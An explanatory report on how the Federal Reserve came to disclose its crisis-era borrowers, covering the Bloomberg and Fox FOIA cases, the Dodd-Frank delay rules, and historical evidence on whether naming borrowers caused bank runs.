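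The Department of Justice objected to Jacobs's comparison, arguing that the program effectiveness test applies only to commercial or financial information from outside the government. An agency must also identify the interest at stake and produce evidence that disclosure would harm it. The test is narrower than a right to withhold any memo, but it would have required judges to assess predictions about bank runs, and Hellerstein and Preska had just reached opposite conclusions on much the same evidence. Jacobs feared that courts would defer to the agency.

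The judge called the Fed's arguments about stigma and runs "plausible, and forcefully made". But he said Congress had not written an exemption for them, and the Board should ask Congress if it wanted one.

The Second Circuit set aside Hellerstein's ruling for the same reasons. It agreed with the Fed that the Reserve Banks do not lend on the Board's behalf, because the Board has no legal power to make loans. However, the Board's own regulations treated some official files at the Reserve Banks as Board records, so the Board had to search them. The Fed's division into a federal agency and twelve separate corporations therefore protected it less than it had claimed.

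### What the courts left undecided

Once the Second Circuit had found that the information did not come from the borrowers, it had no need to ask whether disclosure would harm them. Radez, in *The Freedom of Information Act Exemption 4*, a law review note, criticises the court for putting off the question of how FOIA should treat damage to a company's reputation. The three rulings compare as follows:

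| Ruling | Did the loan details come from the borrower? | Would naming borrowers harm them? | Can the Fed withhold names to protect its programmes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellerstein, July 2009 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Preska, August 2009 | Only the names | Not proved | No |
| Second Circuit, March 2010 | No | Not decided | No |

No court decided whether the danger of disclosure fades with time. When the Second Circuit heard the case, the loans in Pittman's request were more than a year and a half old, and Bloomberg argued that the information had gone stale. Saltzman, the Clearing House's general counsel, and Giuffra, who argued its appeal, give its response in *Clearing House Association Joins Board of Governors of the Fed. v. Bloomberg*. They contend that staleness would vary by bank and by loan, and that the appeals court could not settle the question because Preska had not examined it. The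 dispute over staleness was the closest the litigation came to the question of how long a delay should last.

The banks' best example of harm was Northern Rock, a British lender whose depositors rushed to withdraw their money when the BBC reported that the Bank of England was supporting it. But they learned of the support while the bank still depended on it, so the episode is much better evidence against immediate disclosure than against naming a borrower two years later. The Clearing House also cited Bear Stearns and Washington Mutual among six institutions that failed or nearly failed after rumours or reports of weakness. Those cases show how quickly creditors can leave, but they do not isolate the effect of disclosing a central bank loan.

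### The banks appeal without the Fed

In May 2010 the Board and the Clearing House asked the full Second Circuit to rehear the case, and the court refused in August. In between, Congress passed a law that set disclosure delays for later loans and required the Fed to publish details of its crisis programmes by 1 December 2010. That publication named the borrowers from the Term Auction Facility and the two programmes for primary dealers, so only the discount window loans were still in dispute.

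The Fed appealed no further, the New York Times reported, but the Clearing House, whose members included Bank of America, Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo, went on to the Supreme Court. In February 2011 the government's lawyers, responding for the Board, told the Court that the Second Circuit had been wrong on both points but asked it not to take the case. They argued that a decision would affect only old discount window loans, because the new law had already settled when the Fed must name later borrowers. If courts began to apply the Second Circuit's reasoning to other agencies in ways that damaged their programmes, they said, the Supreme Court could correct it then.

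On 21 March 2011, the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear the banks' appeal. Vicini explained in a Reuters report that such a refusal is not a ruling on the merits. The Second Circuit's decision stood, but it did not bind federal courts in the rest of the country. The Los Angeles Times' *Fed to release bank loan data after Supreme Court rejects appeal* reported that the Fed had five days to comply, and that no court had previously forced it to name discount window borrowers.

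### What the Fed released

On 31 March 2011 the Fed handed out a CD with nearly 900 files and 25,000 pages, far more than the 231 pages in the Bloomberg case, according to PBS NewsHour's *New Records Reveal Extent of Fed's Reach During Financial Crisis* (2011). Fox's requests went back to August 2007, and the Board also released records from a related Fox case. The Federal Reserve Board's notice about the release, *Freedom of Information Office* (2012), gives the period as 8 August 2007 to 1 March 2010. The Board marked parts outside the news organisations' requests "NR" and supplied copies to anyone who asked. Page counts differ partly because some combine several releases. DataHub's *Federal Reserve Loans to Banks During Financial Crisis* quotes a Bloomberg total of 29,000 pages, which includes documents from December 2010 and July 2011.

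According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Disclosing Borrowing Information* (2011), the files contained borrowers' names, the amounts and dates of their loans, and limited information about collateral. The Reserve Banks contacted every affected bank before the release. Reporters could now see who had borrowed from the discount window, but they still had little information about how the Fed had valued the collateral for those loans, which Pittman had originally asked about.

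Nobody had chosen the delay, and it varied from loan to loan. On the day of the release, the oldest loans in the files were almost 44 months old and the newest 13 months. Loans from October 2008, when the panic was at its worst, were about 29 months old. That is somewhat longer than the Fed waits to name discount window borrowers under the 2010 law. The market's reaction to the release is therefore evidence about late disclosure, and it cannot show what would have happened if the Fed had published the names during the panic.

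The lawsuits and the 2010 law left some borrowers unnamed. The court-ordered files end on 1 March 2010, and the law covers only discount window loans outstanding on or after 21 July 2010. A bank that borrowed in April 2010 and repaid in May appears in neither set of records. Loans from before August 2007 also stayed secret.

### Would the Fed lose the same case today?

In 2019 the Supreme Court changed the meaning of "confidential" in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much money individual shops received through the food stamp programme. For almost 50 years, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Issues FOIA Exemption 4 Guidance Following Argus Leader* (2019), courts had let agencies withhold such information only if its release would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped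 that requirement and held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Crowell & Moring notes that the Justice Department's guidance does not currently require the agency to have given that assurance when it received the information.

The Fed would have a much stronger argument about confidentiality under this test. Banks try hard to keep their discount window borrowing private, and the Boston Fed's website had promised them no public disclosure of individual borrowers. Preska gave such promises little weight, but they would now help the Fed, which would no longer have to prove that rivals would exploit the names. The rejection of the program effectiveness test also looks less secure. A Department of Justice guide to Exemption 4 quotes the Supreme Court's remark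 that FOIA balances disclosure against other interests, which may include reassuring companies so that they "will cooperate in federal programs".

However, in *Argus Leader* the Supreme Court interpreted only the word "confidential", not the phrase "obtained from a person". The Justice Department's guide and *FOIA Exemption 4 After Argus Leader And The FOIA Improvement Act* (Castellano, 2022) both treat the two as separate requirements. A trial judge in the Second Circuit would still have to follow Jacobs's opinion, and would order disclosure of a loan however carefully the bank and the Fed had kept it secret.

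Judges elsewhere have more room to disagree. The guide cites a 2021 decision by a federal court in Washington that let the Environmental Protection Agency withhold the names of oil refineries. The judge wrote that a refinery has a business interest both in having applied for an exemption from the agency's rules and in whether it received one. That passage is about whether the information is commercial, which Bloomberg never disputed, so it does not contradict Jacobs. But the judge treated the company's request and the agency's answer as a single piece of business information, much as Hellerstein did.

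The point now matters little for the Fed's own loans, because the 2010 law keeps the details confidential under FOIA until they are due for publication. It matters more for agencies that have no such law. If a federal agency ordered an AI halt, the order would be the agency's own act in Jacobs's sense, so Exemption 4 would probably not protect the order's date or the name of the company that received it. To withhold those details, the agency would need another exemption, such as the one for classified national security information. It could more easily withhold the developer's test results, because it would have obtained them from the developer.

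## How does the delay in the Dodd-Frank Act work?

The Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law enacted on 21 July 2010, requires the Fed to name every discount window borrower 24 to 27 months after the loan, and every borrower from a section 13(3) facility one year after the facility closes. Until then, nobody has a right to the names under FOIA. Congress granted this temporary exemption four months after the Second Circuit told the Fed to ask Congress for any exemption it wanted.

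### What the Fed must publish

The act added section 11(s) to the Federal Reserve Act. In the U.S. Code, the official compilation of federal statutes, it appears as 12 U.S.C. 248(s). Its first paragraph requires the Board to disclose four things about each loan:

- "the names and identifying details" of the borrower
- the amount
- the interest rate
- the types and amounts of collateral

This is more than Bloomberg would have learned from the 231 pages it sued for, which left out interest rates and collateral. But Mark Pittman had also asked about haircuts and about collateral the Fed had rejected, and the paragraph mentions neither. The published data can therefore show what a bank pledged, but not whether the Fed valued it sensibly.

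Discount window borrowing reached a record after Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023. Two years later the Fed published the individual loans, and ABA Banking Journal (2025) reported that most of the borrowing came from a single bank, First Republic. Without the borrowers' names, the total might have suggested that many banks were in trouble.

Section 11(s) also covers the securities trades the Fed makes with private firms to steer interest rates. These follow the same timetable as discount window loans. Another paragraph protects people who never dealt with the Fed. If a bank pledges a pool of mortgages, the Board does not have to reveal personal details about the households that owe the money.

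### The date for a discount window loan

The Fed must disclose the details of a discount window loan on "the last day of the eighth calendar quarter" after the quarter in which the bank borrowed. For a loan made in the first quarter of 2023, the eight quarters began in April 2023 and ended on 31 March 2025. A bank that borrowed on 3 January 2023 therefore had almost 27 months before the Fed named it, while one that borrowed on 31 March had exactly 24. If a bank borrowed on the next business day, 3 April, the Fed named it three months later because the loan fell in the next quarter.

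The first batch covered loans from late July to the end of September 2010. It was due on Sunday, 30 September 2012, and the Fed published it the Friday before. Later releases have attracted attention soon after they were due. For example, data on loans from the last quarter of 2022 were due on 31 December 2024. Four weeks later, Bloomberg Law's *Billionaire Beal's Bank Scored Record Year After Tapping the Fed* (2025) identified Beal Bank USA, a small Las Vegas bank, as the discount window's biggest borrower just before the 2023 crisis.

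These dates don't depend on market conditions. Disclosure of loans from the first quarter of 2021 was due on 31 March 2023, three weeks after Silicon Valley Bank failed and while depositors were still leaving First Republic. A two-year delay makes it unlikely that a list of loans will be published during the panic in which they were made, but it could still be published during a later one.

### The date for an emergency facility

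All the borrowers from a section 13(3) facility share one release date, a year after the Board ends the facility's authorisation. If a facility stays open for two years, its first borrowers wait three years and its last borrowers wait one. When a bank borrows, it cannot be sure of the release date, because the Fed may extend the facility. Labonte notes that in the 2008 crisis the Fed frequently announced closing dates for its programmes and typically revised them as conditions changed.

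Since the year starts only when the Board closes the facility, the Board could postpone publication by never closing it. Paragraph 5 partly prevents this by providing that a facility "shall be deemed to have terminated" 24 months after it stops lending, even if the Board has not closed it. The names are then due a year later, three years after the last loan.

The paragraph does not apply to a facility that is still lending. Section 13(3), as published on the Federal Reserve's website, requires the Fed to have procedures that end each programme in a "timely and orderly fashion", but it does not limit how many years a programme can run.

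### How the rule worked for the Bank Term Funding Program

The Fed announced the Bank Term Funding Program on 12 March 2023, two days after Silicon Valley Bank failed. It offered banks loans of up to a year against government-backed securities. It valued the securities at face value, although many were worth less in the market because interest rates had risen. According to the Federal Reserve's *Bank Term Funding Program*, new lending ended on 11 March 2024, so the Fed was due to publish the borrowers' names on 11 March 2025. If the Board had stopped lending but left the programme formally open, the Fed would not have had to publish them until March 2027.

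The Fed appears to have met the earlier date. On 14 March 2025, *Over 1,600 financial firms tap Fed's emergency lending tool* (2025), a Bloomberg story in The Star, named the largest borrowers using data that the Fed had released "recently". The Fed's page for the programme links to the data but does not give the release date. *The Federal Reserve's Response to the 2023 Banking Turmoil* (Arseneau, Klee and colleagues, 2025) counts 9,812 loans to 1,804 banks and other deposit-taking institutions.

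On the programme's first day of lending, Bloomberg's *Fed to Publish New Emergency Loan Totals This Week Without Naming Names* (2023) reported that borrowers would remain unnamed for two years. That was about right for banks that borrowed that day, but the delay was shorter for later borrowers. The busiest week for new loans began on 15 January 2024, when banks could borrow from the programme at a lower interest rate than they earned on deposits at the Fed. The delay for those borrowers was about 14 months, compared with more than 26 months for a bank that took a discount window loan in the same week.

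| Loan | Names due | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Discount window, 3 January 2023 | 31 March 2025 | Almost 27 months |
| Discount window, 31 March 2023 | 31 March 2025 | 24 months |
| Discount window, 3 April 2023 | 30 June 2025 | Almost 27 months |
| Discount window, 17 January 2024 | 31 March 2026 | More than 26 months |
| Bank Term Funding Program, 13 March 2023 | 11 March 2025 | Almost 24 months |
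| Bank Term Funding Program, 17 January 2024 | 11 March 2025 | Almost 14 months |
| Bank Term Funding Program, 11 March 2024 | 11 March 2025 | 12 months |

A bank that borrowed for a full year on the programme's last day could still have owed the money on the day the Fed named it. This did not happen, but banks repaid the last loans only shortly before the Fed named them. They still owed about $100 million on 28 February 2025, according to a Federal Reserve (2025) update to Congress, and had repaid everything by 7 March, according to Arseneau and colleagues. If the programme had made two-year loans, the Fed could have had to name borrowers a year before they repaid. The delay for an emergency facility therefore covers a borrower's whole loan only if the loan is short.

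### Who can change the date, and who can see the names before it?

The Chair of the Board can publish the details early, but only after deciding that this "would be in the public interest and would not harm the effectiveness" of the facility. For discount window loans and securities trades, the second condition is that publication would not harm their "purpose or conduct". Nothing in section 11(s) allows the Chair, the Board or a court to postpone a release, so Congress rejected the flexibility to delay that many central bankers want. This prevents the Fed from using nervous markets as an excuse to hide an embarrassing loan, but it also means the Fed must publish on schedule when markets really are too nervous.

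Until the due date, the details "shall be confidential", including under FOIA. This brings them within Exemption 3, which covers information that another statute keeps secret. The Fed needs to show only that section 11(s) covers the information and that the date has not arrived. It no longer has to show that it obtained a name from the borrower, or that publishing it would do harm.

The last paragraph of section 11(s) states that nothing in the section is meant to affect FOIA lawsuits filed by 21 July 2010, which included Bloomberg's and Fox's. The Fed was then still asking the full Second Circuit to rehear those two cases, and it could not use the new exemption to win them. The news organisations could not use the new law to get the discount window records sooner either, because it covers only discount window loans made after that date.

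### What Congress learns sooner

For emergency lending under section 13(3), two congressional committees receive information long before the public does: the Senate's banking committee and the House's financial services committee. Within seven days of authorising any assistance, the Board must send them a report that includes:

- why it used its emergency power
- who received the assistance, when, and how much
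- the length of the loan, the collateral and its value, and the interest and fees
- any conditions on the recipient's pay, dividends or other corporate decisions
- the expected cost to taxpayers

Every 30 days after that, the Board must update the committees on the value of the collateral, the income it has received and the expected or final cost. For the Bank Term Funding Program, the first report came on 16 March 2023, four days after the Fed announced the programme. Another 25 followed, and the Fed has put them all on its website. In the last one, the Federal Reserve (2025) reported that banks owed nothing at the end of March 2025 and that the programme had brought in about $9 billion in interest and other income.

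If the Chair requests it in writing, the borrowers' identities, the amounts they borrowed and identifying details of their collateral go only to the "Chairpersons or Ranking Members" of the two committees, according to the U.S. Code. A ranking member is the most senior committee member from the minority party, so at most four legislators see the names. The Chair does not have to show that wider access would cause harm, so it is easier for the Chair to restrict the names within Congress than to publish them early.

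Even those four may not receive every borrower's name. Labonte says the reports give details of all transactions, including borrowers' identities, within seven days, with updates every 30 days. But the statute requires the updates to cover only collateral, income and cost. A report sent four days after a programme opens can name only the banks that have borrowed by then, and most of the Bank Term Funding Program's borrowers came later. On a strict reading of the statute, the Fed could comply without sending those later borrowers' names to anyone in Congress before the public release.

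The seven-day rule better suits a rescue like Bear Stearns's, where the Board authorises one loan and knows who will receive it. However, the Dodd-Frank Act also banned such rescues under section 13(3), which now allows lending only through programmes open to a broad group of borrowers. Discount window loans require no seven-day report, so section 13(3) gives Congress no early notice of who has borrowed there.

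### The release of 1 December 2010

Section 11(s) governs later lending. For the crisis programmes, section 1109 of the Dodd-Frank Act ordered a single release, which the Board made on its website on 1 December 2010. It covered loans and other assistance from 1 December 2007 to 21 July 2010. Baxter and Alvarez (2011), in *Federal Reserve Lending Disclosure*, described the contents to a House subcommittee. Both were senior lawyers at the Fed. The release included:

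- the Term Auction Facility and the two programmes for primary dealers
- programmes to support money market funds, short-term company debt and securities backed by consumer and business loans
- the Fed's purchases of mortgage-backed securities
- dollars supplied to foreign central banks
- the rescues of Bear Stearns and AIG

For the broad lending programmes, the Board published each borrower's name and the loan's amount, date, interest rate and collateral, in spreadsheets that anyone could search and sort. It also had to explain why it had set up each programme. It did not include ordinary discount window loans, and the Fed released those records only the following March, when the lawsuits forced it to.

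As with the court-ordered files, the delay varied from loan to loan. The Term Auction Facility's December 2007 loans were disclosed almost three years after they were made, and its last loans, from March 2010, after about nine months. The facility's loans were legally discount window loans, so section 11(s) would have given the last borrowers a delay of at least two years. Congress therefore gave some past borrowers, who had expected permanent secrecy, a shorter delay than it promised future borrowers.

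The Fed also named some borrowers who had years left to repay. The Term Asset-Backed Securities Loan Facility supported the market for securities backed by car loans, student loans and similar debts by lending to investors who bought them. It still had about $1.2 billion outstanding at the end of October 2012, and its last loans were not due until March 2015. Because these borrowers had fixed terms in which to repay the Fed, they had less to fear from being named than a bank whose depositors could withdraw their money at once.

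### Why one year, and why two?

The conference committee that settled the act's final text explained the delay only briefly, writing that the Fed would publish the details "after a delay that will allow these tools to function effectively". According to Labonte, Congress required the Fed to publish borrowers' names because the secrecy of the crisis programmes had been particularly unpopular with some. The delay was a compromise between the demand for disclosure and the fear of stigma.

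Baxter and Alvarez told the subcommittee that the delays struck "an important balance" between the public's interest in the borrowers' names and the Fed's ability to do its job. They feared that faster publication would discourage banks from borrowing from the Fed. Short-term interest rates would then become more volatile, and the strain could reduce lending to households and small businesses. This is a reason to delay publication, but not a reason to choose two years over one or three.

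It also does not explain why the discount window has a longer delay than an emergency facility. One possible reason is that a facility closes when the emergency is over, whereas the discount window never closes, so its delay has to run from the loan. That would justify different starting points. It may also justify some difference in length, since a year after a facility closes can be two years or more after a loan. But borrowers who take loans shortly before a facility closes get much less time than discount window borrowers, and the Fed's lawyers did not suggest that they need less.

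### The Inspector General's study

Congress asked the Board's inspector general, its internal watchdog, to examine the new FOIA exemption and recommend whether to keep it. The law allowed 30 months, and the Federal Reserve OIG's *No Changes Recommended to Freedom of Information Act Exemption* (2013) appeared on 18 January 2013, three days before the deadline.

Its reasoning had three parts. First, the Fed had never used the exemption. Between 21 July 2010 and 31 October 2012, the Board and the Federal Open Market Committee received 2,033 FOIA requests. At most 20 of these, or fewer than 1 percent, concerned the kinds of lending and trading that section 11(s) covers, and the Fed refused none of them under the exemption. The inspector general concluded that the exemption had not affected the public's access to information.

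Second, the public could already learn a lot about the Fed's lending from weekly totals, programme rules, audits and the two sets of individual loans that the Fed had published under the act. Third, earlier publication might harm borrowers and make the Fed's lending less effective. Fed officials told the inspector general that, without the exemption, banks might put off borrowing until they were under enormous pressure.

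The first part is weak because a reporter who knows that the law keeps a bank's name confidential for two years has little reason to ask for it. The absence of refusals may therefore mean that the exemption discouraged requests. The inspector general did not report asking journalists or other likely requesters, and all the interviews listed in the study were with Fed officials and staff.

The study also came too early to test the delay. By the end of the review period, the Fed had published only one batch of discount window loans under section 11(s), which had been public for less than five weeks. Those loans were made over about ten weeks in the summer of 2010, well after the worst of the crisis. No new section 13(3) facility had opened, so the one-year rule had not yet been used.

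The inspector general used older cases to show what earlier publication might do, and acknowledged that there were few modern ones. Besides Northern Rock, the study describes a 1991 run on Citigroup's branches in Asia, which followed a statement in Congress that the bank was "technically insolvent" and suspicions that it was benefiting from the discount window. The claim of insolvency alone could have frightened depositors, and another international bank had recently collapsed. The study's third case, the 2008 run on money market funds, began with one fund's losses on the failed investment bank Lehman Brothers, not with news of a central bank loan.

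All three runs followed fresh news, so they cannot show whether secrecy should last six months or two years. Some of the officials thought even the existing delay was too short, and said some institutions had already told them they would not borrow. They were less worried about securities trades, because dealers had kept doing business with the Fed.

The inspector general recommended no change, and the Board agreed. Congress had asked only whether to keep the exemption, so the study did not compare delays of different lengths. Section 11(s) does not require a second study, although the Fed has since published many more batches of loan records and the names from a new emergency facility.

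## What happened to borrowers when their names came out?

Naming borrowers during a panic has led depositors to withdraw their money, most clearly in the United States in 1932 and in Britain in 2007. When the Fed named banks in 2010 and 2011, after the panic had passed, no runs followed, and some of the banks' shares rose. In 2020 the Fed named some borrowers within weeks, apparently without harm, but few of them had depositors who could run. These cases differed in several ways besides the length of the delay.

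### How the 1932 lists became public

The Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC) was a federal agency that began lending to banks and other firms on 2 February 1932, during the Great Depression. Most banks could not borrow from the Fed because they were not members of the Federal Reserve System. Anbil and Vossmeyer (2017), in *Liquidity from Two Lending Facilities*, count 7,246 members among 18,734 banks. The RFC lent to both members and non-members. It charged more than the Fed but offered longer loans and was less strict about collateral. It kept its borrowers' names secret and used codes in messages to its local offices.

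A law of 21 July 1932 required the RFC to report the names of new borrowers to Congress every month. President Hoover had planned to veto it, but the Senate majority leader assured him that the names would not become public without Congress's approval. The clerks of the two chambers were to hold the reports until Congress returned in December. On 22 August, South Trimble, the clerk of the House of Representatives, released the first report anyway, and the *New York Times* printed it. The RFC had approved the listed loans between 21 and 31 July, so the borrowers' names came out 22 to 32 days later.

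Trimble released four more lists, the last on 26 January 1933. Together the five lists covered every loan approved between 21 July and the end of 1932, as well as loans of more than $100,000 going back to February.

Economists have studied the episode closely because Trimble published every name he had. The first list included banks whose loans the RFC approved on 21 July but not those approved the day before, a difference that had little to do with the banks' health. The older loans on the later lists are harder to compare fairly, because the $100,000 threshold selected larger banks.

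### What the lists did to deposits and borrowing

Anbil (2018), in *Managing stigma during a financial crisis*, finds that depositors withdrew more from banks on the lists than from banks left off them. According to Vossmeyer (2016), in *Analysis of Stigma and Bank Behavior*, an early draft of that study estimated that being named lowered a bank's ratio of deposits to assets by 5 to 7 percent. That is a serious loss, but much smaller than the loss in a run that empties a bank.

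In a working-paper version, *Managing Stigma during a Financial Crisis* (2017), Anbil also reported that the stigma on the first banks named faded once other banks appeared on later lists. The published article's abstract omits this finding, so it is less secure than the main one, but it is plausible. Vossmeyer points out that when the first list appeared, the public did not know how many banks the RFC was helping. By June 1933, 44 percent of all American banks had received an RFC loan, and a depositor could learn less from finding a bank among so many.

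The lists also affected banks that had not yet borrowed. Vossmeyer counted applications to the RFC from banks in Alabama, Arkansas, Michigan, Mississippi and Tennessee. New applicants averaged 3.45 a day before the first list came out and 0.60 a day from then until federal deposit insurance began in 1934. Total requests fell only from 4.71 to 4.03 a day, because banks that had already borrowed kept applying.

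In Vossmeyer's statistical model, publishing borrowers' names raised the chance of a day with no new applicants by 23 percentage points. Applications dropped after newspapers printed the list on 22 August. Once the model accounts for that date, the law passed a month earlier has no clear effect, which suggests that banks had believed Congress would keep the names confidential.

New applications to the RFC might have fallen even without the leak, since the banks in most need would have applied first, and Vossmeyer's daily counts include no secret lender for comparison. *The Quality of Banks at Stigmatized Lending Facilities* (Anbil and Vossmeyer, 2019) makes that comparison for 270 national banks in the Fed's Atlanta district, which could borrow from either the RFC or the Fed's discount window, where loans were still secret. Before the leak, 55 percent of the borrowing banks used only the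 discount window. That share rose after the leak, as new borrowers kept coming to the discount window and few went to the RFC. Banks still needed money, but many now avoided the RFC because their names might come out.

The banks that stayed with the RFC turned out to be weaker than those that later used only the discount window. The two groups' balance sheets had looked much alike at the end of 1931, but by the end of 1933 the RFC banks held fewer Treasury securities, which a bank can sell quickly in an emergency. The gap equaled 12 percent of deposits, and 21 percent for the banks Trimble had named. This is close to the spiral in Hu and Zhang's model. Anbil and Vossmeyer see one advantage in this split, which is that supervisors could tell from a bank's choice of lender that the bank needed watching.

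Fear of exposure may not explain all of this sorting. The discount window accepted only Treasury securities and gold as collateral for advances. In a sample of RFC applications, 60 percent of the collateral was corporate bonds, and RFC examiners rated much of it "poor" or "fair." A bank without Treasuries or gold to pledge could not have switched to the discount window even if it feared being named on the next list.

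### Did publication make banks fail?

Estimates of the damage vary with the banks that researchers use for comparison. Anbil and Vossmeyer (2017) compare 55 named banks with 105 that borrowed only from the discount window. After the first list came out, the named banks' loans to customers fell by 15 percentage points more, measured against total assets six months earlier, and their holdings of bonds and other securities fell by 10 points more. Banks that kept using the RFC after the leak also shrank relative to discount window borrowers, but by about 5 points on each measure. Only some of these banks were named.

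These figures probably overstate the effect of publication. Anbil and Vossmeyer count a failed bank's loans and securities as zero, so a few failures can change the average a lot. The named banks had also chosen a different lender from the comparison banks, perhaps because they were already in worse shape. Anbil and Vossmeyer also find that named banks were 52 percentage points more likely to borrow from the RFC after the first list, but this is partly true by definition, because some of those banks were named for loans they took after that list.

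Vossmeyer's 2016 study makes a more like-for-like comparison. It covers all 1,794 banks operating in the five states, including those outside the Federal Reserve System. Of these, 908 applied to the RFC, which approved about 800, and 192 appeared in the newspaper lists. Vossmeyer models together the bank's decision to apply, the RFC's decision to lend and the bank's later lending, because a bank that never applied might have been very healthy or beyond help.

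For every $10,000 borrowed from the RFC, the average approved bank had $5,740 more in loans to its customers in January 1935. Naming the bank reduced that amount by $319 and raised the bank's chance of failure by about half a percentage point, or roughly one extra failure among the 192 named banks.

Banks' reluctance to apply may have done more harm than the naming. Vossmeyer identified 218 banks that never applied but looked like banks the RFC approved. If they had borrowed, each $10,000 would have supported an estimated $6,640 of lending, and their chance of failure would have been 1.6 percentage points lower, enough to save three or four of the 37 that failed. But nobody knows why these banks did not apply, and some may have had good reasons that don't appear on their balance sheets. Vossmeyer also chose the 218 partly by judgement.

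In the published version, *Analysis of Stigma and Bank Credit Provision* (2019), Vossmeyer concludes that stigma hindered the programme and slowed lending. Neither version shows that the lists caused a wave of failures. The study measures lending in 1935, after deposit insurance had begun, so it could also miss severe but short-lived harm in the winter of 1932.

Before these studies, economic historians disagreed about the effects of publishing the lists. Vossmeyer recounts that Butkiewicz (1995) followed the RFC's total lending over time and found that publication cancelled out the programme's early benefits, but Mason (2001) used records of individual banks and found positive effects. Mason's sample contained only members of the Federal Reserve System, which tended to be healthier and could turn to the discount window instead. The result may therefore not hold for the small country banks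 the RFC was mainly meant to help.

The loans themselves could also have frightened depositors. Vossmeyer writes that in its first year the RFC took a bank's best and most easily sold assets as collateral, which would leave less for depositors if the bank failed. The poor collateral in the sample of applications suggests that the RFC did not always do this. Borrowers left off the lists had pledged collateral too, so the terms of the loans cannot easily explain why named borrowers did worse than unnamed ones.

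### Northern Rock: a leak, a weak bank and partial insurance

The inspector general and the banks' lawyers both cited Northern Rock as an example of what prompt disclosure can do. On the evening of Thursday 13 September 2007, the BBC reported that the mortgage lender had asked the Bank of England for emergency support. Depositors queued outside its branches on Friday, Saturday and Monday. The government guaranteed their deposits on Monday evening, and the queues soon disappeared.

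The leak brought the news forward, but the authorities were about to announce the support anyway. They had planned to do so the following Monday and had already moved the announcement to Friday morning because of rumours. Mervyn King, the Bank's governor, told Parliament's Treasury Committee that he would have preferred to lend covertly, as the Bank had done in the 1990s, but that European rules on disclosure to investors prevented it. (A year later the Bank did lend secretly to two much larger banks.) Because of the leak, depositors heard about the loan before the authorities could explain it. Depositors might have reacted more calmly to a prepared announcement, or they might still have queued on Friday.

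Northern Rock was in serious trouble before the BBC's report. It raised only about a quarter of its money from ordinary savers and most of the rest from investors, by selling bonds backed by its mortgages and borrowing in the money markets. Those markets froze on 9 August, and within days the bank had warned its regulator that it might run short. Professional lenders had therefore been withdrawing money for a month before savers did, and that earlier run was why Northern Rock needed the Bank of England's help. The government nationalised Northern Rock in February 2008, and it is hard to argue that the bank would have prospered without the BBC's report.

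Savers also had a good reason to queue. British deposit insurance covered the first £2,000 in full and 90 percent of the next £33,000. A saver with £20,000 could therefore lose £1,800 if the bank failed, and might wait months for the rest, while queuing took only a morning. The guarantee cleared the queues even though Northern Rock's mortgages were no better and people still knew about the loan, which suggests that the limits of deposit insurance mattered a great deal.

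American evidence from the 1930s also suggests that deposit insurance makes bad news less dangerous. After the national bank holiday of March 1933, when the government closed every bank for several days, New York's regulator stopped publishing the balance sheets of state-chartered banks for two years, while the regulator of nationally chartered banks kept publishing theirs. Anderson and Copeland (2019), in *Information Management in Times of Crisis*, find that the state banks lost significantly fewer deposits than the national banks in 1933. The difference disappeared in 1934, after federal deposit insurance began, although the state banks' figures were still secret. Depositors learn more from a balance sheet than from a borrower's name, but in both cases insured depositors have little reason to act on the information.

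Northern Rock is a single case with no comparison group, so nobody can say precisely how much the leak, the bank's condition and the insurance scheme each contributed to the run. The bank needed to borrow because of its condition. News of the loan started the queues, and partial insurance made it sensible for depositors to join them. A two-year delay in disclosure would have kept the news from starting the queues, but it would not have brought back the investors who had stopped lending to the bank.

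### The American releases of December 2010 and March 2011

The Fed named its crisis borrowers in two stages, first under the Dodd-Frank Act and then under the court order. The main study of how investors reacted is *Consequences of Mandated Bank Liquidity Disclosures* (Kleymenova, 2013), a preliminary paper that focuses on the discount window records released on 31 March 2011.

Kleymenova studied 197 publicly traded bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) that had borrowed from the discount window. She matched each with a company that had not borrowed but had been about as likely to, judging by its size, capital, profits, property lending and other features. She left out eight of the largest financial companies because investors may have expected the government to rescue them whatever the records contained.

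After the release, the shares of discount window borrowers rose by about 1 percent more than those of similar companies over four trading days. They should have fallen if investors had seen a loan as a sign of hidden weakness. The simple difference between the two groups was 0.95 percentage points, which was only weakly statistically significant. Trading in the borrowers' shares fell, which Kleymenova takes as a sign that investors agreed about what the records meant.

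Issuing bonds also became cheaper for the borrowers. In the two quarters after the release, the interest rates on their new bonds were 1.16 percentage points lower than those of similar companies, after adjusting for earlier differences between the two groups.

Being named could be good news for a bank. Kleymenova studied borrowers from the part of the discount window open only to sound banks with adequate collateral, so a name in the records also showed that the Fed had thought the bank sound during the crisis. Borrowing was also common in those years. According to Olin Business School's *New research confirms Fed’s positive role during financial crisis* (2017), 20 percent of small American banks and 62 percent of bigger ones borrowed through the auctions or the discount window during the crisis, a total of more than 2,000 banks.

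Several details make the favourable reaction less impressive. Investors knew from 21 March, when the Supreme Court refused to hear the banks' appeal, that the records would be released. Kleymenova notes that between then and the release, banks' shares did worse than expected and the gap between buying and selling prices widened, so part of the later gain may have been relief. The rise in share prices also came mainly from banks that had also used the Term Auction Facility, and the Fed had already named those banks in December. A saving of 1.16 percentage points is very large to attribute to news of loans that the banks had repaid at least a year earlier, so other differences between the companies probably account for some of it.

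The December release seems to have gone worse for the banks it named. Kleymenova reports, without giving the full results, that borrowers from the Term Auction Facility saw their cost of issuing bonds rise by 0.73 percentage points. This is odd, because the auctions were supposed to carry less stigma than the discount window. The newest loans in the December records were about four months more recent when published than those in the discount window files, but that is weak evidence that a slightly longer delay turned bad news into good.

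The study also covers only companies that were still trading in 2011, so it leaves out banks that borrowed and then failed before anyone could react to their names. It measures the reactions of shareholders and bondholders, which may differ from those of depositors. Kleymenova had no direct measure of what other banks charged the borrowers for overnight loans, where stigma might be strongest.

### How banks changed after March 2011

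Although investors had not punished them, the named banks became more cautious. Kleymenova finds that they increased the share of assets they could sell quickly, from an average of 26 percent, by about 0.7 percentage points relative to similar banks. They also pledged less of their assets as collateral and moved towards safer assets. They did not cut lending overall.

They also appear to have stopped using the discount window. Some of the banks in the study had borrowed between July 2010 and March 2011, but none of them appears in the Fed's records for the next two quarters, which it published in June and September 2013. Kleymenova concludes that the banks were trying to avoid being named again.

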